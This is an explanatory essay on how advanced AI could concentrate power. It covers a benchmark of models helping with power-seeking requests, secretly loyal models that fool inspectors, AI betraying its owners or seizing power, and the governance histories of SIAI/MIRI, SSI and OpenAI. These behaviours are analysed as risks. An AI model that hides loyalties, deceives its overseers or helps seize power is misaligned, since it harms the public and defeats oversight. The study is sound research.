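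Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to take part in a seizure of power, and AI models might refuse too. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 576 requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. The models refused 3.1% of requests that would give the user power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those that would take power from someone else without giving the user any, and 23.6% of those that would transfer power from someone else to the user. For these transfers, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the party losing power was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

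The models treated taking power from a society as more serious than taking it from one person, but they still helped more often than not. They gave similar answers to newcomers and to users who were already dominant, though they were slightly less likely to help the powerful when the researchers pooled all three kinds of request.

The experiment is a poor guide to what would happen in a coup. The requests included no method and nothing illegal, and many such ambitions are ordinary, such as wanting a promotion that would displace one's boss. The researchers looked only at each model's first answer, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A developer's leaders would also not have to use the public version. Forethought notes that employees already have access to "helpful-only" models with few safety guardrails.

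### Hidden loyalties

An AI could also appear to work for an institution while secretly advancing someone else's interests, as a spy does. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading developer, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might try the same thing.

In April 2025, building a secret loyalty into a prominent model without being noticed would have been very hard. It would have taken a lot of technical work by people who might talk, and although researchers had trained models to deceive their users, the deception was basic and easy to discover. Automating AI research would make a secret loyalty easier to hide, because fewer people would see how the company trained its models, and one generation of compromised models could help compromise the next.

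An army would presumably test any AI it bought for hidden loyalties. But the company selling it might have better AI than the army's inspectors, and the inspectors might not get to see the model's inner workings or training data. Detection methods will also improve, and nobody yet knows whether hiding a loyalty or finding one will be easier.

### Exclusive access

The first two dangers mostly require governments and armies to rely on AI. Exclusive access could be dangerous even if they did not, because a few people with much better AI than everyone else could use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. Forethought acknowledges that rival groups could keep each other in check if everyone had the same abilities.

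According to the report, access will probably narrow in two ways. The number of frontier developers could fall because building AI becomes more expensive or because a government merges them into a single project. Access could also narrow inside each developer. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and they will have good reasons to hold back the most dangerous abilities for longer. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted use, and a head of state could do so citing national security. The researchers who now share that access would lose it if AI replaced them.

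A group with superior AI would not need to overpower a whole army, because some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. The group might take control of military robots by hacking them, or build its own force without employing people who could alert the public. It might also use AI for familiar tactics such as spreading propaganda and finding weaknesses in a constitution.

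*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the extreme case as a "snap coup", in which whoever controls a superintelligence can subvert any political or military authority. This would follow if the AI were powerful enough, but assuming that much power comes close to assuming the conclusion. In less extreme cases, the group controlling the AI has to act before its rivals catch up and before anyone finds out, and the size of its lead determines how long it has.

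### How a small lead could become a large one

An intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. A rival that automates its research later can make the same gains, but by then the leader will have made further gains.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why the lead can grow even when both developers follow the same path. If ability doubles at regular intervals, a developer that is three months ahead always has the same proportional advantage. If the doublings come faster and faster, three months' head start is worth more and more. The advantage is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time, provided the doubling time holds steady over those three months:

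| Time for ability to double | Advantage of a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 2 weeks | about 90 times |

"Ability" here means something countable, such as how much research a developer's AI can do in a day. A 90-fold advantage in ability would not necessarily make the developer 90 times as powerful, because persuading a parliament or building a factory might still take months.

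The acceleration might also stop early, because testing new ideas requires many chips, which take time to make. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there may be no intelligence explosion, or only a brief one that lets slower developers catch up. If the rival follows three months later at the same speed, the leader has only three months to turn its advantage into something permanent, such as control of an army or a law against competitors.

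The signs of an intelligence explosion would be progress that keeps speeding up because AI does the research and, probably, one developer pulling away from the others. Tools that only make human engineers faster would not be enough. In 2026 there are still five large frontier developers, so if an explosion has begun, it has not yet allowed one of them to shut out the rest. But this is weak evidence about the next few years because, as the table shows, a lead barely grows until the doubling time is very short, and then it grows quickly.

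### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose power gradually, without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money by working, and companies compete to sell them what they want. If AI did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to provide what workers want.

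Control of such an AI could become power over everyone else without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human judgement will lose business to one that lets faster, cheaper AI decide. Employers have to pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for people, but not for AI. Students have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon have, and if fewer people learn it, employers have more reason to use AI.

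Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or government payments, but their share of the economy and their say in it shrink towards zero. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich by standard measures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that this process could begin before AI can work alone, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working without it, even if their work reflects human values less well.

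Automation would also change how governments raise money. 80,000 Hours points out that a government has a financial interest in its people's health and happiness, because happier and healthier people are more productive and pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax instead, the government would have to avoid offending those companies.

*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI, compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are high-income countries whose governments share a good deal of money with their people but very little power. Norway shares both, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. The comparison suggests that ordinary people's prospects depend heavily on which institutions exist before the money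 arrives.

Elections might continue throughout. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined an America in which the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins, and most people are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people read and believe.

Voters could resist this only if they understood what was happening, and 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why they might not. Companies and governments might keep their AI work secret. Events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People might come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, perhaps without anyone intending it. Those with the best AI could also tailor a separate campaign to influence each member of a legislature. The charity says this part of its argument is the least studied.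 *Extreme power concentration* cites some evidence for the last point, a British government study that found AI more persuasive than expert canvassers in ordinary conversations, but this doesn't show that AI could control what a whole country believes.

A more speculative route is for one country or company to outgrow the rest of the world. No country now accounts for much more than a quarter of the world economy, and no company for as much as 1%. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world economy grew by 30% a year, a rate that some researchers on AI and growth take seriously, while the rest of the world grew by 3%. It would have 99% of the world economy after roughly 25 years. A company starting at 1% would need about 40. The country or company would have to keep its technology to itself throughout, while other countries traded with it, tried to copy it or threatened it. 80,000 Hours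 accepts that such complications make the outcome less likely.

All these slower routes assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for this. It is a strong assumption because the leading companies are borrowing heavily to pay for their data centres. If households could no longer afford much, or governments stopped working properly, the money for new chips might run out before AI had replaced everyone.

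### Would competition keep power spread out?

Competition is probably the best reason to doubt premise 3. If several companies and governments have AI of similar strength, none of them can easily overthrow the others, just as no general can easily overthrow a democracy today. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers it "pretty likely" that governments will step in or that rivals will hold each other in check, so that normal democratic rules still apply. Voters who now oppose a wealth tax might change their minds if the very rich no longer worked and never died. Competition for customers could also give ordinary people better and better AI of their own.

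But even if many developers compete with each other, they may all depend on a few suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the supply chain, used the same index to measure concentration at every stage and found that it increases with distance from the finished product. The paper also cites economic research on how a firm with market power can buy political influence and use it to protect its market position.

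Competition between owners also does little for people who own nothing. *Extreme power concentration* argues that it hardly matters to them whether developers, chipmakers or businesses using AI get the profits, because all three belong to owners of capital, and capital is far more concentrated than labour. That goes a little too far, since strong competition could lower prices for everyone, and pension funds also own shares. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says that where the gains will go is a hard economic question that depends on conditions in several markets. It also notes that people would still have the right to vote and to regulate AI.

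Competition therefore offers strong protection against a coup, so long as no developer gets very far ahead. It offers less protection against people losing their bargaining power, because it is one of the things that pushes firms to replace them with AI.

### Could the owners lose control themselves?

The rich might not stay in charge of an AI economy, even if they owned all of it at the start. Europe's landed aristocracy owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but within 100 to 200 years it became a minor force. It knew about farmland, but the new fortunes came from factories, mines and railways, and often went to founders who started small and reinvested their profits.

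Existing owners' share of wealth could decline this way even if nobody confiscated anything. Suppose the economy grows so much in each generation that old fortunes become tiny compared with new ones, and that existing owners capture half of the new wealth each time. The original owners' share of the total would fall below 1% after seven generations. Even if existing owners captured 99% each time, the original owners' share would halve after 69 generations. In a very fast-growing economy, each of these generations might last only a few years.

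This is a good argument against the permanent rule of today's rich, but everyone else can take little comfort from it. The aristocrats lost their power to industrialists, and ordinary people gained some of it largely because the industrialists needed them to work in the factories. The owners of an automated economy would not need their labour. The newcomers who displaced today's rich might be the founders of AI companies, or AI systems that traded and accumulated property for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues take the second possibility seriously. They doubt that people could effectively oversee AI labour too fast, extensive and complex for them to follow, so the owners might remain owners in name while AI systems made the decisions.

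The AI might also turn against its owners. Yudkowsky argued long ago that people who fight over control of an AI may not be able to control it. Forethought accepts that a group could seize power with AI that only appears loyal, and then lose power to the AI. Davidson has noted how alike the two dangers are. In both, someone builds superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for itself because its goals are wrong or for the small group that controls it.

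Fear that an AI might betray its users could protect everyone else, but only until researchers learned to make AI reliable. Someone planning a coup might hesitate to rely on an AI that could turn against them, and 80,000 Hours adds that governments and companies would deploy AI more slowly if they did not trust it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma. AI that does what people intend is less likely to disempower humanity on its own initiative, but more useful to people who want to do so themselves. Hibbard's second premise comes true only if the technical problem has been largely solved, so solving that problem would increase the political risk.

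### Is rule by a few better than the alternatives?

Some people might accept concentrated power in exchange for safety. A developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to neglect precautions. If one country ruled the world, the great powers could not go to war with each other. Terrorists could not use the most capable AI to make biological weapons if only one group had it.

80,000 Hours acknowledges these benefits but gives two replies. First, regulation, international agreements and better technical methods could reduce the same risks without putting anyone in charge of everything. Second, the benefits would come only after the most dangerous part, the struggle to take charge. If companies and governments believed that the winner would rule forever, they would take greater risks to win and might attack each other to avoid losing.

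In 2012 a reader of Hibbard's exchange with Muehlhauser doubted that anyone would build an AI for an exclusive club, because supporters and staff would object to the unfairness and a fair project would raise money more easily. Even if someone did, he argued, the result would not be so bad, because the members would care at least a little about other people. If their AI spent just 0.001% of its resources on everyone else, the outcome would be worse than a fully fair one by a factor of 100,000, but he considered that negligible compared with the difference between a good AI and one that kills everybody.

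The first half of this is less convincing now that developers have raised hundreds of billions of dollars from investors who expect a return, without promising everyone an equal share. Staff can still object, but they would lose that power if AI replaced them.

How much 0.001% would buy depends on the size of the economy. The world now produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so 0.001% is $1.2 billion, or about 15 cents per person. For 0.001% to equal today's entire output, the economy would have to grow 100,000-fold, which would take about 390 years at 3% a year or 44 years at 30%. If the owners eventually captured most of the Sun's energy, 0.001% of it would be about 200 million times what humanity uses now. People could live very well on that, but to survive until then they would need a larger share from the owners.

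Whether a factor of 100,000 is negligible also depends on how one measures value. If the value of a future rises in proportion to the resources people have, everyone outside the club has lost 99.999% of what they could have had, and extinction would be hardly any worse for them. The argument makes more sense if most of the value comes from the first small share of resources, which keeps people alive, healthy and reasonably free. Rule by a few could then be far better than extinction for anyone who received that share.

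Whether they would receive it depends on the rulers' goodwill, since nothing would force the rulers to provide it. Most people care about strangers a little, and a ruler whose position was completely secure would have less reason to censor or torture anyone. But people who are willing to seize power by force may not be typical, and power could corrupt those who began with good intentions. The Khmer Rouge, an example 80,000 Hours gives, killed a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. Regimes like that have so far ended, because rulers die, lose wars or face revolts. An AI government might keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, its subjects would have no labour to withhold, and if it governed the whole world, no foreign army could remove it.

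Rule by a few could therefore mean anything from comfortable lives without a vote to something many people would consider worse than death. Even if it were much better than extinction on average, it could deserve just as much attention, because if it were a tenth as bad and ten times as likely, the expected harm would be the same.

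## Could a small safety organisation build it first?

If controlling a superintelligence would bring power over everyone else, well-meaning people might try to build one first. SIAI planned for a small, careful team to work out how to make an AI Friendly, then build it before a careless project built anything comparable. Anna Salamon, who worked at SIAI, once described the task as discovering differential equations before anyone unconcerned with Friendliness had discovered algebra.

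SIAI could not outspend Google, so the plan relied on insight counting for more than resources. Yudkowsky's 2001 model, in which the cleverest team creates AI first, gave SIAI reason to hope. Critics attacked the plan between 2010 and 2013, mostly on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky had founded.

### "Just go do it"

Five people met on 27 October 2013 to discuss MIRI's strategy (MIRI, 2014). Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI. The others were Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher and now the head of Anthropic.

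In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with Friendliness and probably never would, "so our mission: just go do it". He said the work did not have to happen in "MIRI's basement", but whoever did it would need, from the start, far more concern for safety than any AI project then showed. He had little hope of approaching a careless project thirty years later with results that would make its AI safe.

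Muehlhauser compared building safe AI to writing autopilot software, which engineers design very differently from software that only has to solve a problem quickly. He guessed that the fastest route to general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which nobody would choose for safety. A small safety team with little money would therefore have to take a slower route and still finish first.

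Steinhardt suggested avoiding the race by doing more technical research on safety, which he thought would let developers add it to a design later. Amodei was also sceptical that safety had to go in at the lowest level. He imagined Google building a visual system as good as a human's, whose inner workings nobody understood, and asked whether including it would make an AI unsafe. Yudkowsky was content to use such a component if it did not choose the AI's actions or rewrite its code, but he would not rely on testing to show that the whole machine was safe. An AI might make people happy in 10,000 trials while really aiming at smiles, and its programmers might not notice until it was powerful enough to produce smiles without happiness.

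Frontier developers have in effect accepted Steinhardt's answer. They train models that nobody fully understands, then test and correct their behaviour. Nobody has tried this on a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky could still be right. But if the method works, a safety organisation can contribute without building anything itself.

### Economic and political forces

One early critic on LessWrong thought SIAI lacked political savvy. He argued that economic and political motives shape history more than technology does, and that no mathematical insight would let anyone write a self-improving AI in a hundred lines of code. Building one would take a large, expensive collaboration, which he doubted would ever happen. He expected voters to ban general AI to protect their jobs. He also expected companies not to sell a product that improved itself, because their customers would never need to buy an upgrade.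 He thought SIAI might even do harm by persuading the public that experts had the danger under control.

Others replied that the public tends to ignore abstract, unprecedented dangers. Newspapers had covered stem cells far more than recent advances in machine learning. AI would also take over work such as medical diagnosis gradually, so there would be no obvious moment to ban it.

The critic was right that these forces would outweigh a small charity, but wrong that they would lead to a ban. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into building general AI, and voters have not stopped them. This is worse for SIAI's plan than a ban, which would have given a small team more time.

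SIAI's supporters also argued that SIAI didn't need a good chance of success, because nobody else was taking the problem seriously. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met relied on a version of this argument, that the goal was important enough to justify pursuing even an infinitesimal chance of success. He rejected the argument, and had noted in 2012 that Yudkowsky did too.

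### Doing the capability work as well

One reply to Salamon's comparison is that SIAI would have to discover both algebra and differential equations, because nobody can discover the second without knowing the first. A critic made the same point about AI in 2013, arguing that researchers could not begin on many problems of Friendliness until they were most of the way to building a general AI, and that solving those problems would then take a long time. A defender of MIRI agreed, but said that researchers could start on some of the other problems at once. The critic answered that MIRI was instead studying decision theory and how to reason about unproven mathematics, which he thought would bring AI closer for everyone.

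Yudkowsky had moved in the same direction. In 2001 he expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as much effort as the rest of the AI. In the 2013 conversation he said about 10% of the work would be specifying how the AI should arrive at its values, and 90% would be getting the rest of the AI right so that the specification kept working as the AI improved itself. On that view, a safety team could not borrow a rival's design and add Friendliness to it.

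Suppose building the AI takes W units of work and making it safe takes another S. A team that does both will finish before rivals who skip the safety work only if it works more than 1 + S/W times as fast as they do. It would have to be more than 10% faster if safety adds a tenth to the work, and more than twice as fast if safety doubles it.

A small safety organisation could use everything its rivals published and keep its own discoveries secret. One LessWrong user suggested that responsible groups should share their insights with a newcomer only after a long probation and a commitment to stay for life. But secrecy makes recruitment harder, leaves fewer people to notice mistakes, and fails if somebody steals the results.

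### When trying does more harm than good

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, asked Carl Shulman, a researcher at SIAI, how able a team would have to be before its attempt did more good than harm. The team might create an unfriendly AI by accident, leak discoveries that helped others create one, or start an arms race. Dai sketched a chart of how the likely outcome would change with the team's ability. A weak team would produce nothing, and an extremely able one might succeed. Teams in between would be able to build a powerful AI but not to make it safe, so hiring cleverer people could make a project more dangerous.

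The disagreement can be put in numbers. Let b be the chance of a good outcome if the team does nothing. If the team tries, it succeeds with probability p, causes a disaster with probability q, and otherwise leaves the world's chances as they were. The chance of a good outcome is then p + (1 − p − q)b, which is greater than b only if

p / q > b / (1 − b)

| Chance of a good outcome without the team | Odds of success to disaster the team must beat |
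|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 |

SIAI expected careless projects to end in catastrophe, so its staff could think even a dangerous attempt to build the AI themselves was worthwhile. Anyone who expected the world to manage fairly well without SIAI would want a much better chance of success before supporting such an attempt.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) imagined that the institute had built its AI and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument for its Friendliness. He still thought that switching it on would lead to disaster more than 90% of the time, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and learn from the results. At those odds, switching it on would improve the world's chance of avoiding disaster only if that chance was below 10% without it.

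Karnofsky explained his pessimism by quoting a comment by Dai. Dai feared that a team would prove its design safe, then discover that the proof contained a mistake or relied on a faulty definition of safety. Cryptographers often make both kinds of mistake about security, even after decades of practice. When someone objected that proofs about ordinary algorithms seem to fail less often, Dai replied that programmers can test an algorithm, and that it is easier to define what an algorithm should do than what a secure system should withstand. Friendliness seemed to him even harder to test and define than security.

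Shulman thought that Dai paid too much attention to talent. He cared more about how well the team's members reasoned, what motivated them and what kind of institution they worked in. He wanted them to develop the theory of Friendliness before writing code, and he wanted to choose people who would abandon a design if they could not show that it was safe, which Yudkowsky called "halt, melt, and catch fire". Shulman expected that with such a team, many projects that might have ended in disaster would instead produce nothing.

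A small team could greatly improve its odds by being willing to stop. Suppose it has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of disaster, and then learns to recognise and abandon eight out of nine of the designs that would have ended in disaster. Its odds of success against disaster improve from 1:9 to 1:1. Before, its attempt was worthwhile only if the world's chances of success without it were below 10%, but now they only need to be below 50%.

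But Dai's objection still applies to mistakes the team does not recognise. A faulty proof would remove the doubts that would make the team stop. A rival close to finishing would also give the team a strong reason to carry on. Shulman's answer therefore works best without a race, but the plan existed because SIAI expected one.

In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong discussion of the critique, one participant replied that not trying was worse, since careless projects would almost certainly produce an unfriendly AI. Others worried that an AI with almost the right values could be worse than one with entirely wrong values. If one value were reversed, the AI might keep people alive in misery. The formula counts every disaster as equally bad, so it leaves this risk out.

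### Was SIAI up to the job?

Karnofsky also doubted that SIAI was the right organisation. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time writing blog posts and teaching people to reason better, and they published little research. Its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly endorsed its specific arguments. Its budget for 2009 was $541,080, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A thief took $118,803 of SIAI's budget, more than a fifth.

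Karnofsky advised donors to withhold their money from SIAI. Muehlhauser, who read the critique before it appeared, generally agreed with its complaints about SIAI's past competence. He said that where Karnofsky was wrong, SIAI had not explained why in clear writing. He added in a comment on the post that the organisation was making comprehensive changes.

Karnofsky proposed building a "tool" instead of an "agent". Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. He thought a far more intelligent AI could work the same way and then help people solve the problem of Friendliness. Some people told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy would be security measures to prevent people from launching dangerous AI. Hibbard's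 political argument had led him to much the same conclusion, that somebody has to make the builders use a safe design.

### Who chose them?

Even a competent team would face the objection that nobody elected it. A handful of researchers who decided how a superintelligence behaves would hold the kind of concentrated power that Hibbard feared, and voters could not remove them.

One LessWrong user was horrified that people who believed SIAI's predictions would trust such a small group to shape the universe. SIAI told everyone to assume the worst about an AI until somebody proved it Friendly, and he thought outsiders should treat SIAI the same way. In the discussion of Karnofsky's first objection, another participant warned that an isolated team would be vulnerable to groupthink. He wrote that if a group announced it was building a superintelligence and told everyone to just trust them, people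 should shout for someone to stop them.

SIAI's main answer was Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to give everyone's wishes equal weight. SIAI also promised to be more open. Muehlhauser planned a web page with its strategic plan and tax filings, and he was already publishing monthly progress reports. He opposed publishing the minutes of board meetings because SIAI would have to spend a lot of time explaining each decision. He also expected to learn more about strategy from an hour each with the experts Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom than from four hours writing up his ideas for the public. Salamon admitted that a detailed public discussion of strategy would alienate some of SIAI's supporters.

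Equal weight would limit the team's power if the team kept its promise and the design worked, but outsiders could not check either. The team would also decide how the AI worked out what people would wish for if they knew more, and a different method might give a very different result. Openness about finances and strategy would help the public judge the team but would not give anyone the power to stop it. To deserve trust, the team would also need to be open about the design, but that would help its rivals, and the team needed secrecy to win the race.

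SIAI's supporters could fairly reply that the public would not be in charge if the team gave up. The decision would go to whichever company or government finished first, and the public elects neither a company's directors nor a charity's researchers. This is a good reply to anyone who would leave the matter to companies, but it does not answer Hibbard, who wanted elected governments to set the rules for all developers.

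### How MIRI gave up the plan

MIRI made progress on the theory. In 2016, its researcher Scott Garrabrant developed logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and improving those probabilities over time. But this was a long way from a design for a safe AI. By about 2018, a staff member was saying that MIRI did not aim to build general AI itself and that its strategy was separate from what it hoped some group in the world would do.

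In November 2018 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, announced that MIRI would keep new research private unless it decided there was a good reason to publish. He worried that some of the work might help others build more capable AI. The policy protected against that, but it also deprived MIRI of the outside criticism that Karnofsky had said it needed. Two years later Soares wrote that the main research effort, begun in 2017, had largely failed, and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their priority.

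MIRI then turned to persuading the public and governments. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. One reader welcomed it as humble and timely, but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could adapt to policy work. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

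Given the dilemma Hibbard described in 2006, MIRI eventually chose to rely on governments, though it wants them to stop everyone from building superintelligent AI and has no design for them to enforce. It did so mainly because it doubted that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, not because it had come to share Hibbard's confidence in voters.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

A newer company has revived much of the original plan. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" on its website, which Singh quotes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* According to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, the founders wanted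 to "scale in peace", without commercial interests compromising the work. SSI published no research in its first two years, and in August 2026 it had a little over 50 employees.

A small staff has not made it cheap to run. Fortune (2025) and Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* described its early investors and what they thought it was worth:

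| Date | Money raised | Reported value of SSI | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and others |
| By April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks, Alphabet, Nvidia and others |
| July 2026 | $5 billion | not reported | Nvidia |

These sums add up to the $8 billion that Singh reports, although Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion. Eight billion dollars is about 15,000 times SIAI's 2009 budget, but it would have covered Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for only a little over five months in the first half of 2026.

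The money has come from the kind of organisation that Hibbard expected to own the strongest AI. Alphabet owns Google, which competes with SSI and also sells it access to chips. Nvidia has promised SSI access to Vera Rubin, its new computing platform. Xataka argues that Nvidia would not have invested so much without reasonable certainty that the work was leading somewhere. But Globes' Hebrew report *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* suggests that the money will probably return to Nvidia when SSI buys its chips. If so, Nvidia could justify the investment with much less certainty about SSI's work.

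SSI has no customers whose demands could compromise its research, but it still has to satisfy investors. Globes reports that several are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show some progress towards a product. A richer competitor can also hire away the people a small team depends on, as happened when Gross left for Meta.

Sutskever offers a reason why a small team might still succeed. According to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks more data and compute will still bring improvements, but the next fundamental advance will require new ideas. One of the main problems he sees is that models generalise much less well than people do. If he is right, ideas could again matter more than resources, as SIAI had assumed.

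Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research companies that raised a combined $23 billion from investors over two years, although fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial. A small group with a famous founder can therefore get several years of research funding before it has anything to sell, which SIAI could not do.

SSI has not yet shown publicly that the bet will succeed. Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides invested in SSI, said it would release its first model in August 2026, but Singh's account from October describes only its funding and aims. According to rumours in August, SSI had a model that keeps learning after training by updating its weights as it reads. If true, that would be good evidence that a team of about 50 can still find something the largest developers have missed. It would be weaker evidence for SIAI's plan, because SSI had billions of dollars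 and help from two of the world's richest companies.

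## Can a non-profit or a safety-minded company keep control of what it builds?

SIAI never had investors, but nobody has reached the frontier of AI without investors or a rich parent company. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic took the money and tried to limit the control that came with it. OpenAI relied on a charity, DeepMind on an agreement with its parent company, and Anthropic on a trust. If any of these arrangements works, Hibbard's second premise is wrong, because the owners of the strongest AI will not be free to choose its goals.

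### OpenAI's charity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its backers, who included Elon Musk, promised $1 billion but gave less than a fifth of it. By 2017 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for compute, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. The talks broke down over who would control it. Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive. In an email that later became public through Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, told him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control" over the AI. Musk left the board in February 2018.

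In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the charity's control. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, which was 100 times for the earliest investors, and any profit above that would go to the charity. The charity's board ran the company, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. The company advised investors in its operating agreement to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft still invested $1 billion that year, and by 2023 it had committed about $13 billion, much of it as computing time.

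### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on it with Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this without asking Microsoft.

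Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had changed his mind, was one of them. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. When executives warned the board that OpenAI might collapse, Toner reportedly replied that this could be consistent with the company's mission.

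On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman did not immediately regain his, and he accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. He rejoined the board that month.

Altman's firing is limited evidence about whether a charity can put safety before profit. WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, although Toner later said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors also explained their decision so poorly that employees had little reason to support them. A board with a clear case and a successor ready might have kept the support of more employees.

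But the OpenAI case was a good test of how much control a board gets from the power to dismiss a chief executive. After a dismissal, the board controls only what remains of the company. Suppose the directors think the company would do twice as much good under someone else. Dismissing the chief executive then helps only if more than half of the company's abilities survive. OpenAI was about to lose 91% of its staff, so a new leader would have had to do about eleven times as much good with each remaining employee to match what the company did before. The work would probably have continued at Microsoft, which already supplied the compute and had a licence to much of the technology, and the charity would have had no say in it there.

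The threat worked because so many people made it and they had somewhere to go. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned. Leike complained that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. OpenAI disbanded their team and carried on, because a company can replace a few researchers much more easily than 700 employees.

### What the charity kept

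Investors then began to make their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its legal form. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The following March, SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, which would reportedly shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Before that round, OpenAI had proposed that the charity give up control of the company in exchange for shares.

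The law gave two outsiders a say in this. A charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court to make OpenAI do so. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. The attorneys general also secured these conditions:

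- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- When directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The foundation has one advantage over the old board in that two state governments can now hold OpenAI to written terms. But almost the same people, including Altman, sit on both the foundation's board and the company's, so the foundation's directors would mostly be removing themselves if they removed the company's directors. Staff and investors could still leave, as they threatened to in 2023.

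The charity also gave up the cap on investors' profits. Suppose that the most investors could ever have received under the cap was $1 trillion. The table shows how much the charity would have received under the old rule, and how much it would receive from 26% of the shares:

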